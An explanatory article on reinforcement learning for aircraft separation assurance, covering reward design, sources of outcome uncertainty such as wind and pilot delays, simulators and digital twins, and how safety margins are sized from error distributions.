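# Training reinforcement learning agents to keep safety margins when actions have uncertain outcomes

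## Keeping aircraft apart with reinforcement learning

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart while getting them to their destinations without much delay. A controller watches positions on radar, predicts where each aircraft will be over the next several minutes, and orders a change of heading, speed or altitude when two would pass too close. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have applied it to air traffic control partly because a trained agent can choose actions immediately, with little computation, even in dense traffic.

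An aircraft may not fly exactly as the agent instructed. Wind, a late response from the pilot or imprecise flying can put it a mile or more from its planned position, and too close to another aircraft if the plan only just met the required distance. A safety margin is extra distance planned to absorb such errors. Every extra mile also takes time and fuel, and the agent can learn how much distance is enough only from the errors and rewards its designers include in training.

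### Separation, conflict and closest approach

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the separation minimum, the smallest distance controllers may allow between two aircraft. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles (NM, 1.85 km each) for en route traffic below about 60,000 feet, and at 3 NM near airports and in some designated areas with suitable radar coverage. Its *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to about 41,000 feet, and generally at 2,000 feet above that. Controllers have to maintain only one of the two minimums. An aircraft may fly directly over another if it is 1,000 feet higher, so a loss of separation happens only when both distances are too small at once.

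Most losses of separation do not come close to a collision. Two airliners that pass 4.9 NM apart at the same altitude have lost separation, even though they are almost 30,000 feet apart. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is a much closer pass, and its definition varies. The FAA counts an NMAC when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or when a crew reports a collision hazard. The technical standard for airborne collision avoidance equipment uses 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, according to *NMAC* (2022), an entry in the online safety reference SKYbrary.

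Drone researchers choose their own thresholds for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, set the threshold at 100 metres and penalise anything closer than 500 metres. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, use 100 metres as both the separation standard and the NMAC threshold, so every loss of separation in their study counts as an NMAC. Comparing NMAC rates between studies makes sense only after checking their thresholds.

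A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, meaning that the two aircraft will come closer than the minimum if nobody intervenes. Researchers also use this term loosely. For example, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) call an actual breach a conflict in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*.

When both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, predicting a conflict takes a short calculation. Let r be the position of aircraft A relative to aircraft B, and v the velocity of A relative to B. After a time t the relative position is r + tv, and the square of the distance is |r|² + 2t(r · v) + t²|v|². Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the time T at which the aircraft reach their closest point of approach, and from T follows the miss distance d, the distance between them at that point:

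T = −(r · v) / |v|²

d = |r + Tv|

The dot product r · v is the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward components. If it is negative, the aircraft are getting closer. If it is positive, they are already moving apart, so T is in the past and the distance between them will keep growing.

Two aircraft are at the same altitude, each flying at 400 knots (nautical miles per hour). A flies east and B flies north, on tracks that cross at right angles. A is 38.6 NM short of the crossing point and B is 41.4 NM short. With the east component first and north second, r is (−38.6, 41.4) and v is (400, −400). Then T is 32,000 divided by 320,000, which is 0.1 hours, or six minutes. At that time A will be 1.4 NM past the crossing point and B will be 1.4 NM short of it, which puts them 2 NM apart. The minimum is 5 NM, so the aircraft are in conflict.

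### One decision as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), the kind of model that also underlies ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) lists the parts of an MDP. The states here are the possible positions, speeds and headings of A and B, and the actions are the orders the agent can give, including no order. The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The agent receives a reward, a single number, after every step. A discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

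A state is "Markov" if it includes everything from the past that helps predict what happens next. Suppose the agent has told aircraft B to turn and B has not yet begun. B's position, speed and current heading are not enough to predict its path, because they are the same whether or not it is about to turn. The state must also include the heading B was told to take.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. The return is the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor of γ: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The same policy can earn different returns from the same starting point because one action can lead to many next states. The goal of training is therefore to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over the possible outcomes.

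In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on nearly the same encounter as the one between A and B. The work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership of the British air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The agent controls two aircraft at the same level that must stay at least 5 NM apart. Every six seconds it can turn either aircraft ten degrees left or right, or leave both alone. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward six minutes (60 steps) away counts for about 55% as much as an immediate one.

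The safety part of their reward depends on D, the present distance between the aircraft, and on d, the miss distance predicted from their present courses. For D below 150 NM it equals (D/150 − 1) × exp(−(d/5)²). The value is always zero or negative, and it is worst when the aircraft are close together and heading for a close pass. The table applies this formula to A and B at the start of the six minutes, when they are 56.6 NM apart. It assumes that B takes up its new course or speed at once and that A flies on unchanged. (The agent of Carvell and colleagues cannot order speed changes. The agents of Brittain and colleagues can order nothing else.)

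| Order to B | Predicted miss distance | Safety reward at this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 NM | −0.53 |
| Turn right 10° | 2.9 NM | −0.44 |
| Slow down by 40 knots | 5.0 NM | −0.23 |
| Turn left 10° | 6.9 NM | −0.09 |

Turning left takes B behind A, which was already going to cross first. Turning right sends B across in front of A, and a ten-degree turn is too small to keep them far enough apart.

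The left turn takes B 6.4 NM off its route by the closest point of approach. Carvell and colleagues penalise this with a second term, which is 0 on the centreline of the route and −0.68 at 6.4 NM. The safety term has double weight in the total. At the closest point it would be −0.84 without the turn and −0.14 with it, so the turn adds 1.40 to the total at that step through safety and subtracts 0.68 through the deviation. A further, smaller penalty for each order keeps the agent from constantly correcting courses.

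Because d is a prediction, this reward changes long before the aircraft are near each other. Carvell and colleagues wanted separation to hold "even if no further instructions are issued". Human controllers work the same way, so that aircraft should still miss each other if the radio fails. Carvell and colleagues object to rewards that penalise only actual losses of separation. The objection seems right, because under such a reward an agent could point two aircraft at each other and turn them away at the last moment without penalty.

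Brittain and colleagues base their reward on the current distance to the nearest aircraft. The reward is −1 for each step spent within 3 NM, their minimum separation, and a graded term applies from 3 to 10 NM. Each speed change carries a penalty of 0.001, so one step of lost separation is penalized as much as a thousand speed changes.

### Training in simulation

The agent learns by trial and error in a simulator, without being given the transition probabilities. It gives an order, the simulator moves the aircraft forward, and the agent receives the new state and a reward. Over millions of steps, outcomes occur at roughly their underlying probabilities. The agent can learn about wind or slow pilots only if the simulator includes them.

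Both groups trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the policy alongside a critic, which predicts the return from each state. PPO makes an action more probable in similar states if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less probable if it turns out worse. It also limits how far one update can move the policy, which keeps a few lucky or unlucky runs from undoing what the agent has already learned.

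Carvell and colleagues first trained their agent for 2 million steps on following routes, then for another 30 million with the safety reward switched on. Each episode covered half an hour of flight, with random routes and starting positions. After training, a small program merged the policy's consecutive ten-degree turns into single orders, such as one turn of 70 degrees. The aircraft lost separation once in 100 test episodes. They lost separation nine times under a second policy, which chose directly among turns of up to 90 degrees and so had 37 possible actions instead of five.

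One loss of separation in a hundred half-hour episodes shows that the agent has learned the task, but that rate is far too high for real traffic. The agent also gave an average of 81 orders per episode, compared with about seven for a policy trained only to follow routes. With two aircraft, that is about 40 orders per aircraft, well over the 30 that the designers had set as the limit for earning a bonus.

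Brittain and colleagues gave every aircraft a copy of one shared network, which chose that aircraft's speed every 12 seconds. They trained it for 100,000 episodes in BlueSky, an air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology, on three sectors with crossing routes, and then ran 200 test episodes of 30 aircraft in each sector. In two sectors, every aircraft got through without a loss of separation. In the third, an average of 29.99 out of 30 did, or all but two of 6,000. With random speed changes, only 10 to 18 of the 30 got through, depending on the sector, so avoiding conflicts was not easy. However, the aircraft were all of one type, and every agent had access to the positions and movements of the others.

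As of late 2026, researchers have studied learned separation policies mostly in simulation. Zongo and Wei note that these policies bring simulated collision rates close to zero as long as the agents receive accurate positions and speeds. The AI system that the FAA is extending to all 22 of its en route centres recommends scheduling changes to relieve congestion and leaves separation to human controllers (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

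### A plan that is right on average

The miss distances in the table assume that B flies exactly as ordered. Suppose instead that the agent orders a turn that aims at a miss distance of 5 + m NM, where m is the safety margin, and that the aircraft achieve

miss distance = 5 + m + e

where e is an error with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 NM. Let the error follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, so that it is as likely to push the aircraft together as apart. A loss of separation occurs when the miss distance is below 5 NM, which is to say when e is less than −m.

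With m = 0, the agent aims for a miss distance of exactly 5 NM. For B, this means a left turn of about six degrees, the smallest that complies with the rules. The aircraft then lose separation whenever e is negative, which has a probability of one half, even though the miss distance would average 5 NM over many such encounters. Flying more precisely, with a standard deviation of 0.1 NM instead of 1 NM, would make the violations smaller, but they would still occur in half of the encounters.

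In a simulator without the error, each of these turns would end at exactly 5 NM. If the reward penalised only actual losses and detours, m = 0 would then earn the best return of any left turn, and an agent that learned it would have learned its task perfectly. The reward used by Carvell and colleagues encourages more distance because its penalty continues beyond the minimum. At a predicted 5 NM, the penalty is still 37% of that for a direct hit. But they chose the formula's scale to give a suitable slope around 5 NM and did not base it on how far aircraft stray from their orders.

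## What makes an action's outcome uncertain

The error e in that calculation stands for everything that can affect the result of an order, including the wind, the pilot, the aircraft and the surrounding traffic. In a Markov decision process, all of these enter through the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a). Outcome uncertainty is the spread of that distribution, meaning which next states can follow an action taken in a given state and how probable each one is. A simulator in which B always reaches the same place after the same order has no outcome uncertainty, because P gives that place a probability of 1.

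The spread of outcomes depends on the order given as well as on the conditions. If B has to fly a compass heading, a crosswind carries it sideways. On a GPS-guided route, B's autopilot corrects for the drift, so the wind mainly makes it early or late. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) applies this in Mallard, a rules-based agent that keeps aircraft on predefined parallel lanes so that most of the remaining uncertainty is about timing.

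### Observation error, model error and attack

An aircraft can also end up in an unexpected place because the agent was wrong about where it started. Suppose the radar picture shows B 41.4 NM short of the crossing point when it is really 39.4 NM short. The agent orders the ten-degree left turn and expects a miss distance of 6.9 NM. B turns at once and follows the order exactly, yet the aircraft pass only 5.4 NM apart. Degraded satellite navigation can also cause this kind of observation error. Combining several radar returns would reduce the error, but not the uncertainty about how soon the pilot will turn.

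Model error means that the simulator has the wrong transition probabilities. If simulated pilots always turn within five seconds but real pilots sometimes take thirty, the agent will learn to give its instructions too late. More training in the same simulator does not help, because it only fits the agent's timing more closely to the five-second delay. Finding the error requires comparing the simulator with real flights.

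In a deliberate attack, a person chooses the error. Someone with a radio might imitate the controller and tell B to turn right, into A's path. The attacker can do this in every encounter, but random noise might produce that turn at that moment only once in a million encounters, so an agent trained on random noise would hardly ever have seen it.

### Wind, turns and climbs

*Trajectory Prediction Sensitivity Analysis Using Monte Carlo Simulations Based on Inputs' Distributions* (Rudnyk, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2019) treats the error in forecast wind speed as normally distributed, with a mean of 1.5 knots and a standard deviation of 9.2 knots, figures taken from an earlier study of flights over Europe. A 10-knot error in the wind along the route puts an aircraft 3.3 NM from its predicted position after 20 minutes. Mori, of Japan's Electronic Navigation Research Institute, found that errors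 in the predicted wind were a main source of errors in predicted speed on oceanic routes.

A wrong wind forecast can bring two aircraft closer together, depending on how they steer. If A and B both hold compass headings in the same wind, the wind carries them equally and their miss distance stays the same. If both follow tracks over the ground, an unexpected wind from the south speeds B up, while A, flying east, only has to correct for drift. If B gains 9.2 knots, its left turn produces a miss distance of 6.4 NM instead of 6.9 NM.

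Aircraft also turn at different rates. The radius of a turn is V² / (g tan φ), where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. In a week of radar data from north-west Europe, Rudnyk and colleagues found that Boeing 737-800s most often banked at around 10 or 25 degrees when turning in a climb or descent. At 400 knots, these angles give radii of 13.2 and 5.0 NM. B would complete a ten-degree turn in 21 seconds at the shallow bank and 8 seconds at the steep one, but this changes the miss distance by only about 0.1 NM. In the simulated flights of Rudnyk and colleagues, bank angle had almost no correlation with errors in predicted position, while wind and cruising speed mattered far more.

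Vertical speed is harder to predict. In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) compared a week of 737-800 descents with predictions from BADA, the aircraft performance model maintained by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. BADA's descent rates were off by an average of 1,009 feet per minute. An error that large, if it lasts, uses up the vertical minimum in one minute. A model that Pepper and colleagues had fitted to local flights reduced the average error to 566 feet per minute, which would still use up the minimum in less than two minutes.

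### Pilots and other traffic

Radar recordings show how pilots respond to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the equipment on airliners that tells the crew to climb, descend or level off when a collision threatens. TCAS times its advisories on the assumption that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, analysed 1,176 advisories from a year of flights in the busiest part of European airspace. Eight seconds after an advisory, pilots were following it correctly by the standard criteria in 38% of the assessed cases and flying in the opposite vertical direction in 34%. Many of the pilots flying the opposite way were late to respond. When TCAS told climbing aircraft to level off, the share of "opposite" responses fell from 42% at eight seconds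 to 14% at sixteen.

The standard criteria can also be too strict at eight seconds. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS tells the crew to descend at the same rate. A pilot who responds exactly as TCAS assumes takes five seconds to react and can only bring the aircraft roughly level in the remaining three, so the pilot fails the test. Michalski and Drozdowski's second method allows for reaction time and acceleration. Under it, 55% of a slightly smaller set of advisories count as followed and only 1% as opposite. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends this method for its members' safety monitoring. It is also the better guide for a simulator, which should not model late pilots as disobedient. But it does not remove the problem, since 15 of 22 crews in level flight who were told to climb showed no response after eight seconds.

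American pilots responded at a similar rate. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) examined 80,955 encounters that began with an advisory to climb or descend. It counted a response if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although pilots are supposed to reach 1,500. Pilots responded in 56% of the encounters, and in 29% of those where the advisory reversed the current climb or descent. Some pilots had good reasons not to respond. Aircraft approaching parallel runways often set off advisories when they are in no danger, and the crews can often see each other.

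Londner and Moss then simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters. When they gave every pilot who received a climb or descend advisory the same average chance of responding, 66%, the simulated risk of a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) was lower than when the chance depended on the encounter. Pilots tended to be least likely to respond where a response would have helped most. Because P(s′ | s, a) depends on the state, a simulator can understate the risk even when its average response rate is correct.

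A simulator of ordinary control instructions should not use these percentages without adjustment, because TCAS intervenes shortly before a possible collision, when a few seconds matter. A controller who turns B six minutes ahead has time to notice that B has not turned and repeat the order.

The other aircraft can also change course. Rudnyk and colleagues report that in 2016, controllers at Maastricht, who handle high-altitude traffic over north-west Europe, gave 79% of flights at least one instruction about route, heading, speed or vertical speed. A program that predicts A's path without knowing about such an instruction can be badly wrong. In their simulation of a route from Paris to Hamburg, a single shortcut took aircraft up to 10 NM from the predicted track. The problem is worse when several agents learn at once, because each agent's behaviour affects the others' transition probabilities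 and keeps changing during training.

The table shows how some of these deviations would affect the ten-degree left turn if nobody corrected them.

| What happens | Miss distance |
|---|---|
| B turns left at once, as ordered | 6.9 NM |
| B's pilot turns 30 seconds late | 6.5 NM |
| B flies 9.2 knots faster than expected | 6.4 NM |
| B's pilot mishears and turns right | 2.9 NM |
| B's pilot does not turn | 2.0 NM |
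| A turns right by ten degrees at the same moment | 2.0 NM |

The wind and the late turn each reduce the miss distance by about half a mile or less. A missed or misheard order reduces it by four or five miles, and outcomes in between are rare. A normal distribution fits these outcomes poorly. If one pilot in a hundred ignores the order and the rest follow it exactly, the average miss distance is 6.85 NM and the standard deviation is 0.49 NM. Under a normal distribution with those values, the chance of a loss of separation would be below 1 in 10,000, but the actual chance is 1 in 100.

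### Putting uncertainty into a simulator

The simplest method is to add noise to the action. The agent orders a turn of ten degrees, and the simulator turns B by ten degrees plus a random amount. This represents imprecise flying well enough, but B still turns immediately and never turns the wrong way, so the agent gains no experience with late or misheard instructions.

To model late responses, the simulator can draw a random delay for each order, and B keeps its old course until the delay has passed. The state then has to include both the pending order and how long it has been pending, since a pilot who has already waited 20 seconds may be about to turn.

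A simulator that works with routes can instead move the turn point by a random distance. At constant speed this is equivalent to a delay, and a 30-second delay at 400 knots moves the turn point 3.3 NM. The miss distance in the table falls by only 0.4 NM because B still spends five and a half of the six minutes on its new course. A delay reduces a turn's benefit by the same fraction as it reduces the time available. If the agent had waited until two minutes before the closest approach, the same delay would remove a quarter of the benefit instead of a twelfth.

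To model wind, the simulator draws a wind error w at the start of each episode, keeps it fixed for the whole flight and hides it from the agent. The transition probabilities become P(s′ | s, a, w). The process is no longer Markov for an agent that sees only current positions, because the drift over the last minute helps predict the drift over the next. A policy that also receives some past positions can estimate w and correct for it.

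### Independent and persistent errors

Whether errors persist can matter more than how large they are. Divide the six minutes before the closest approach into 36 steps of ten seconds, and let each step add a position error with a standard deviation of 0.1 NM. If the errors are independent, some push B forward and others push it back, so they partly cancel out. Their variances add, and the total has a standard deviation of

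0.1 × √36 = 0.6 NM

If the simulator draws the error once and repeats it at every step, nothing cancels, and the standard deviation is

0.1 × 36 = 3.6 NM

Real errors are often partly correlated. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step, the total error has a standard deviation of about 2.3 NM.

The planned left turn leaves a margin of 1.9 NM above the minimum. If the errors were normally distributed and all of the error went into the miss distance, independent errors would use up that margin in about one in 1,300 encounters, while repeated errors would do so in about 30% of encounters. A single step would look equally noisy in both simulators.

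An error of 0.1 NM in ten seconds is 36 knots, about four times the wind error's standard deviation of 9.2 knots, so these totals are larger than wind alone would normally cause. At 9.2 knots, a persistent error adds up to 0.92 NM over the six minutes, and independent errors add up to 0.15 NM. The ratio between the two totals is still six, and it grows with the number of steps.

Making the independent noise larger is a poor remedy. To reach a total of 3.6 NM, each step would need an error of 0.6 NM, which is equivalent to B's speed jumping by 216 knots every ten seconds. An agent trained on that noise would learn to handle motion that no real aircraft produces. It would have no reason to learn the useful response to a real wind, which is to notice the drift early and correct it. Persistent errors are more dangerous than independent ones when the agent gives one order and stops watching, but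 they are easier to correct when it keeps watching.

Rudnyk and colleagues simulated the effect over longer periods. For medium-sized aircraft in cruise, with average observed speeds as inputs, the error along the route had a standard deviation of 1.1 NM after five minutes and 4.1 NM after twenty. If the errors had been independent from moment to moment, the standard deviation would only have doubled over that time. It grew nearly fourfold partly because the simulation drew wind error and cruising speed once per flight phase. That is more realistic than drawing them again every few seconds, though real wind error also changes during a flight.

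### The Project Bluebird digital twin

Recorded flights show how large the deviations are and how long they last, so researchers can fit a simulator to them. Pepper and colleagues did this for Project Bluebird, using a database of more than 20 million flights going back to 2016 to build a "digital twin", a software copy of the airspace that controllers at the London Area Control Centre manage.

The program models climbs and descents with BADA's equations, which balance an aircraft's energy, but replaces their fixed values for speed, thrust and drag with curves that vary with altitude. A statistical method compresses the curves from each recorded flight into a few numbers, and a mixture of normal distributions describes how those numbers vary across flights. To create a new flight, the program draws a set of numbers, rebuilds the curves and runs them through the energy equations, which keep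 the result physically plausible. Because each draw sets the whole curve, an aircraft that starts out climbing slowly tends to keep climbing slowly.

The twin also has a forecast wind, which agents can look up, and a hidden "true" wind, which moves the aircraft. The agent's instructions go through a simulated pilot, which delays them and can be set to misinterpret them. The twin runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, which makes it practical for reinforcement learning.

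Pepper and colleagues tested the twin against recorded flights they had not used to fit it. For descending 737-800s, they compared how long real and simulated aircraft took to reach the bottom of the descent. The two cumulative distributions differed by at most 16 percentage points, and by 32 seconds on average. The researchers call this good agreement and note that regulators have not yet set a threshold. For safety, the match matters most among the rarest and worst descents, and neither measure is very informative about those. The generated speed curves are also smoother than real ones, so the twin probably represents slow, persistent deviations better than sudden ones.

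An agent can use such a simulator during operation as well as in training. Kent and colleagues designed Mallard to test every plan in the twin before giving an order, simulating varying winds, pilots who act late and a 15-minute loss of communication. Mallard accepts only plans that keep the aircraft apart in all these cases. So far it has handled simplified scenarios.

### Randomness and ignorance

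Pepper and colleagues distinguish between aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data cannot remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that data can reduce. Suppose that pilots' delays vary with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Researchers would know the average delay to within about one second after recording 100 delays, and to within about a tenth of a second after recording 10,000. More recordings reduce the model error, but the next pilot's delay still has a standard deviation of 10 seconds.

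Much of what looks random to a controller is only unknown to them. The crew knows the aircraft's weight and the speed it has selected, while a program on the ground often has to assume typical values. When Rudnyk and colleagues gave their predictor the speed settings that aircraft transmit, the standard deviation of the error for medium-sized aircraft in cruise fell by more than a quarter, from 1.1 to 0.8 NM after five minutes and from 4.1 to 2.9 NM after twenty. An agent that receives the selected speed over a data link can therefore plan for a smaller margin. It still has to allow for variation in when the pilot turns, because the pilot may not have decided yet.

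## What a safety margin is and how large it must be

The safety margin is the amount by which the planned miss distance exceeds the separation minimum. For B's ten-degree left turn, it is 1.9 NM. The FAA sets the minimum, but whoever plans the turn chooses the margin, and the aircraft can use all of it without breaking a rule.

The time left before a collision or a loss of separation is how long the agent has to correct a plan. It differs from the margin, which is how much error the plan can take without correction. In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026), the agent's reward includes the predicted time to loss of separation only if that loss falls within a fixed look-ahead period. Without an order, A and B lose separation in about five and a half minutes. Left turns of 7 and 18 degrees both remove the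 predicted loss, so this part of the reward would be the same for both, although their margins are 0.4 and 5.8 NM.

Predicted times also have errors. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra found that with noisy positions and speeds, the chance of detecting a drone conflict falls below 50% when the nominal time to the conflict equals the look-ahead limit.

### Margins counted in random actions

In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) define a safety margin as the largest number of consecutive random actions that an agent could take, starting now, with at most a 5% chance that its expected return falls by more than a chosen tolerance. Their example is Pong, a computer version of table tennis. A player who keeps the ball near the middle of the paddle can make a few mistakes without losing the point, but one who catches it on the edge may lose the point after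 a single wrong move.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the same researchers, gives the method in full. It starts from "true criticality", which is the expected cost of replacing the agent's next n actions with uniformly random ones:

criticality = expected return under the policy − expected return with n random actions first

To estimate criticality, the researchers save the game, let the agent play on normally, then reload the game many times with different random actions and average how much worse the agent does. This is too slow to do during play, so they also compute a quick substitute, the gap between the network's scores for the best and worst available actions. A large gap suggests that the choice of action matters. They measured both quantities in 1,000 games, with 1 to 32 random actions, and for each size of gap found the level that criticality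 stayed below in 95% of cases. During play, they use a lookup table to find the margin for the current gap.

In the Atari shooting game Beamrider, with a tolerance of 0.5 reward units, one agent's margin averaged 3.1 random actions overall and 0.5 in the step before it lost its ship. 47% of its losses came just after decisions with margins in the smallest 5%, so a person who supervised only those decisions would have been watching before nearly half of the losses. The figure was 22% for an agent trained with a different algorithm. The method's usefulness is limited by how well the network's own scores reflect danger.

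For aircraft, this measure leaves out some of the most important disturbances. Uniformly random orders would turn B left about as often as right, so many of them would cancel out, and the agent would regain full control after the last one. A wind error, by contrast, keeps pushing the aircraft the same way while the agent responds. Random orders also take effect every time, so they cannot represent a pilot who ignores one. Because criticality is an average, it can be low even when there is a small chance of disaster. If a loss of separation reduced the return by 20, a 1% chance of one would lower the expected return by only 0.2.

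The procedure would suit aircraft better if designers replaced the random actions with delays and wind errors taken from recorded flights. The margin would then be in seconds or knots.

### From the error to the margin

A margin in nautical miles follows from the size of the errors. If the error e is again normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation is σ, the margin that holds the chance of losing separation to p is

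m = zσ

where z is the number of standard deviations beyond which a fraction p of the distribution lies on one side. For one in a thousand, z is 3.09, and for one in a billion it is 6.00. The table applies the formula to A and B with σ = 1 NM. It assumes that B turns at once.

| Chance of losing separation | Margin | Planned miss distance | Left turn by B | B's distance off route at closest approach |
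|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 NM | 5.0 NM | 6.1° | 4.0 NM |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 NM | 7.3 NM | 10.9° | 6.9 NM |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 NM | 8.1 NM | 12.4° | 7.7 NM |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 NM | 9.8 NM | 15.8° | 9.5 NM |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0 NM | 11.0 NM | 18.4° | 10.8 NM |

The ten-degree turn, with its margin of 1.9 NM, would fail about once in 35 encounters.

Going from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes less than 3 NM of extra margin, but only because the tails of the normal distribution thin out very quickly. If the errors instead followed a double exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the tails would be fatter. One in a thousand would then take a margin of 4.4 NM, and one in a billion would take 14.2 NM.

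Whether real errors are normally distributed depends on which flights are counted. *Conflict Probability Estimation For Free Flight* (Paielli and Erzberger, 1997) assumes normal errors and cites an analysis of more than 4,000 flights in cruise, in which errors along the track were very close to normal. But that analysis excluded flights with delays that unscheduled manoeuvres might have caused.

*A Data-Driven comparison of Trajectory Prediction methodologies using ADS-B data* (Pereboom, 2019) projected 16,000 recorded flights forward from their current speed and heading, including flights that later turned. The errors were not normally distributed at any look-ahead time. In a normal distribution, the mean absolute deviation is about 1.2 times the median absolute deviation. For sideways errors five minutes ahead, the ratio was 11, because most aircraft hardly strayed while a few turned and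 ended up many miles from the projected path.

The normal distribution therefore works fairly well for aircraft that keep to their plan in an uncertain wind, but poorly for aircraft in general. The one-in-a-thousand margin is a reasonable estimate for the first group. The one-in-a-billion margin depends on the far tail of the distribution, and a few thousand flights are too few to test whether the tail is accurate.

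### Why the margin grows with look-ahead time

The standard deviation σ depends on how far ahead the agent plans. The pilot or the flight management system steers the aircraft back to its track, so the sideways error stays roughly constant, at about 0.5 to 1 NM according to Paielli and Erzberger. Along the track, aircraft usually hold an airspeed rather than a position, because correcting for every wind change with the throttle is inefficient. The position error from an unexpected headwind therefore grows, typically by 0.25 NM per minute. The errors in the simulation by Rudnyk and colleagues grew at close to this rate.

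If two aircraft fly at the same speed on tracks that cross at right angles, and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of their miss distance is

σ = √(σ_along² + σ_cross²)

The next table uses 0.25 NM per minute along the track and 0.5 NM across it, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing separation. A and B are still heading for a 2 NM miss, but the agent gives its order at different times. The calculation ignores the small effect of the turn on σ and assumes that nobody corrects the flight afterwards. The last column shows how much farther B has flown than it has progressed along the route by the closest approach.

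| Time before closest approach | σ | Margin | Left turn by B | Extra distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.7 NM | 2.2 NM | 32° | 1.6 NM |
| 6 minutes | 1.6 NM | 4.9 NM | 16° | 1.4 NM |
| 10 minutes | 2.5 NM | 7.9 NM | 13° | 1.6 NM |
| 20 minutes | 5.0 NM | 15.5 NM | 11° | 2.3 NM |

If the agent orders a turn late, the turn has to be sharp, whereas an earlier turn can be gentle but has to allow for much more error. Paielli and Erzberger describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and certainty. In this encounter, the detour is shortest if the agent gives the order four or five minutes ahead.

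The error does not keep growing on every flight. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) calls the constant rate unsuitable for longer flights because it puts no upper limit on the error. An aircraft that has to reach a waypoint at a set time will speed up or slow down to meet it. *Kalman Filtering Based Flight Management System Modeling for AAM Aircraft* (2026) describes a model in which the error builds up for two-thirds of the available time, after which the flight management system brings the aircraft to within ten seconds of its required arrival time. At 400 knots, this limits the final error to 1.1 NM, however long the flight.

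### An ignored instruction

A safety margin does not help when the pilot ignores the instruction. If B flies straight on, the expected miss distance stays at 2 NM, whatever turn the agent ordered. The aircraft then pass m + 3 NM closer than planned, so the error always exceeds the margin m. If pilots ignore 1% of instructions, the chance of losing separation stays at about 1%, even with the 18-degree turn, for which the formula gives a chance of one in a billion.

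Including the ignored instructions in σ does not solve the problem, because the errors are then no longer normally distributed. The formula would give a margin of 3.7 NM for a chance of one in a thousand, but the true chance would still be about ten times higher.

To reach one in a thousand, someone has to notice that B has not turned and act again in time in at least nine out of ten such cases. Controllers over the North Atlantic do about that well with a related problem. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, reviews reported errors there every year. In its *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025), the most common crew error in the risky events was failing to act correctly on a text message from controllers, usually by not acting on it at all. The largest category of reported events was confusion between the filed flight plan and the route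 the controllers had cleared. In 90% of those events, a controller stepped in before the aircraft deviated. The true share may be lower, because deviations that nobody notices are not reported.

### How aviation sizes separation

The separation minimum is itself a kind of margin, because it keeps ordinary navigation errors from ending in collisions. A classic way to size such distances is the Reich collision risk model, published in 1966 to help space parallel tracks over the North Atlantic. As Shortle, Xie and colleagues (2003), in *Simulating Collision Probabilities of Landing Airplanes at Non-towered Airports*, explain, it treats each aircraft as a box whose position and speed vary randomly. Two aircraft collide if their boxes touch. For tracks a distance S apart, the expected number of collisions per flight hour has the form

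N = P_y(S) × P_z(0) × K

P_y(S) is the probability that two aircraft on neighbouring tracks overlap sideways. P_z(0) is the probability that two aircraft at the same assigned altitude overlap vertically, which is high because both aim for the same height. K accounts for how often aircraft on the two tracks pass each other, and for their sizes and relative speeds. Planners estimate the probabilities from navigation errors and increase S until N is low enough.

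"Low enough" means below the target level of safety, 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. ICAO equates this to about one fatal accident in 83 years over the North Atlantic at present traffic levels.

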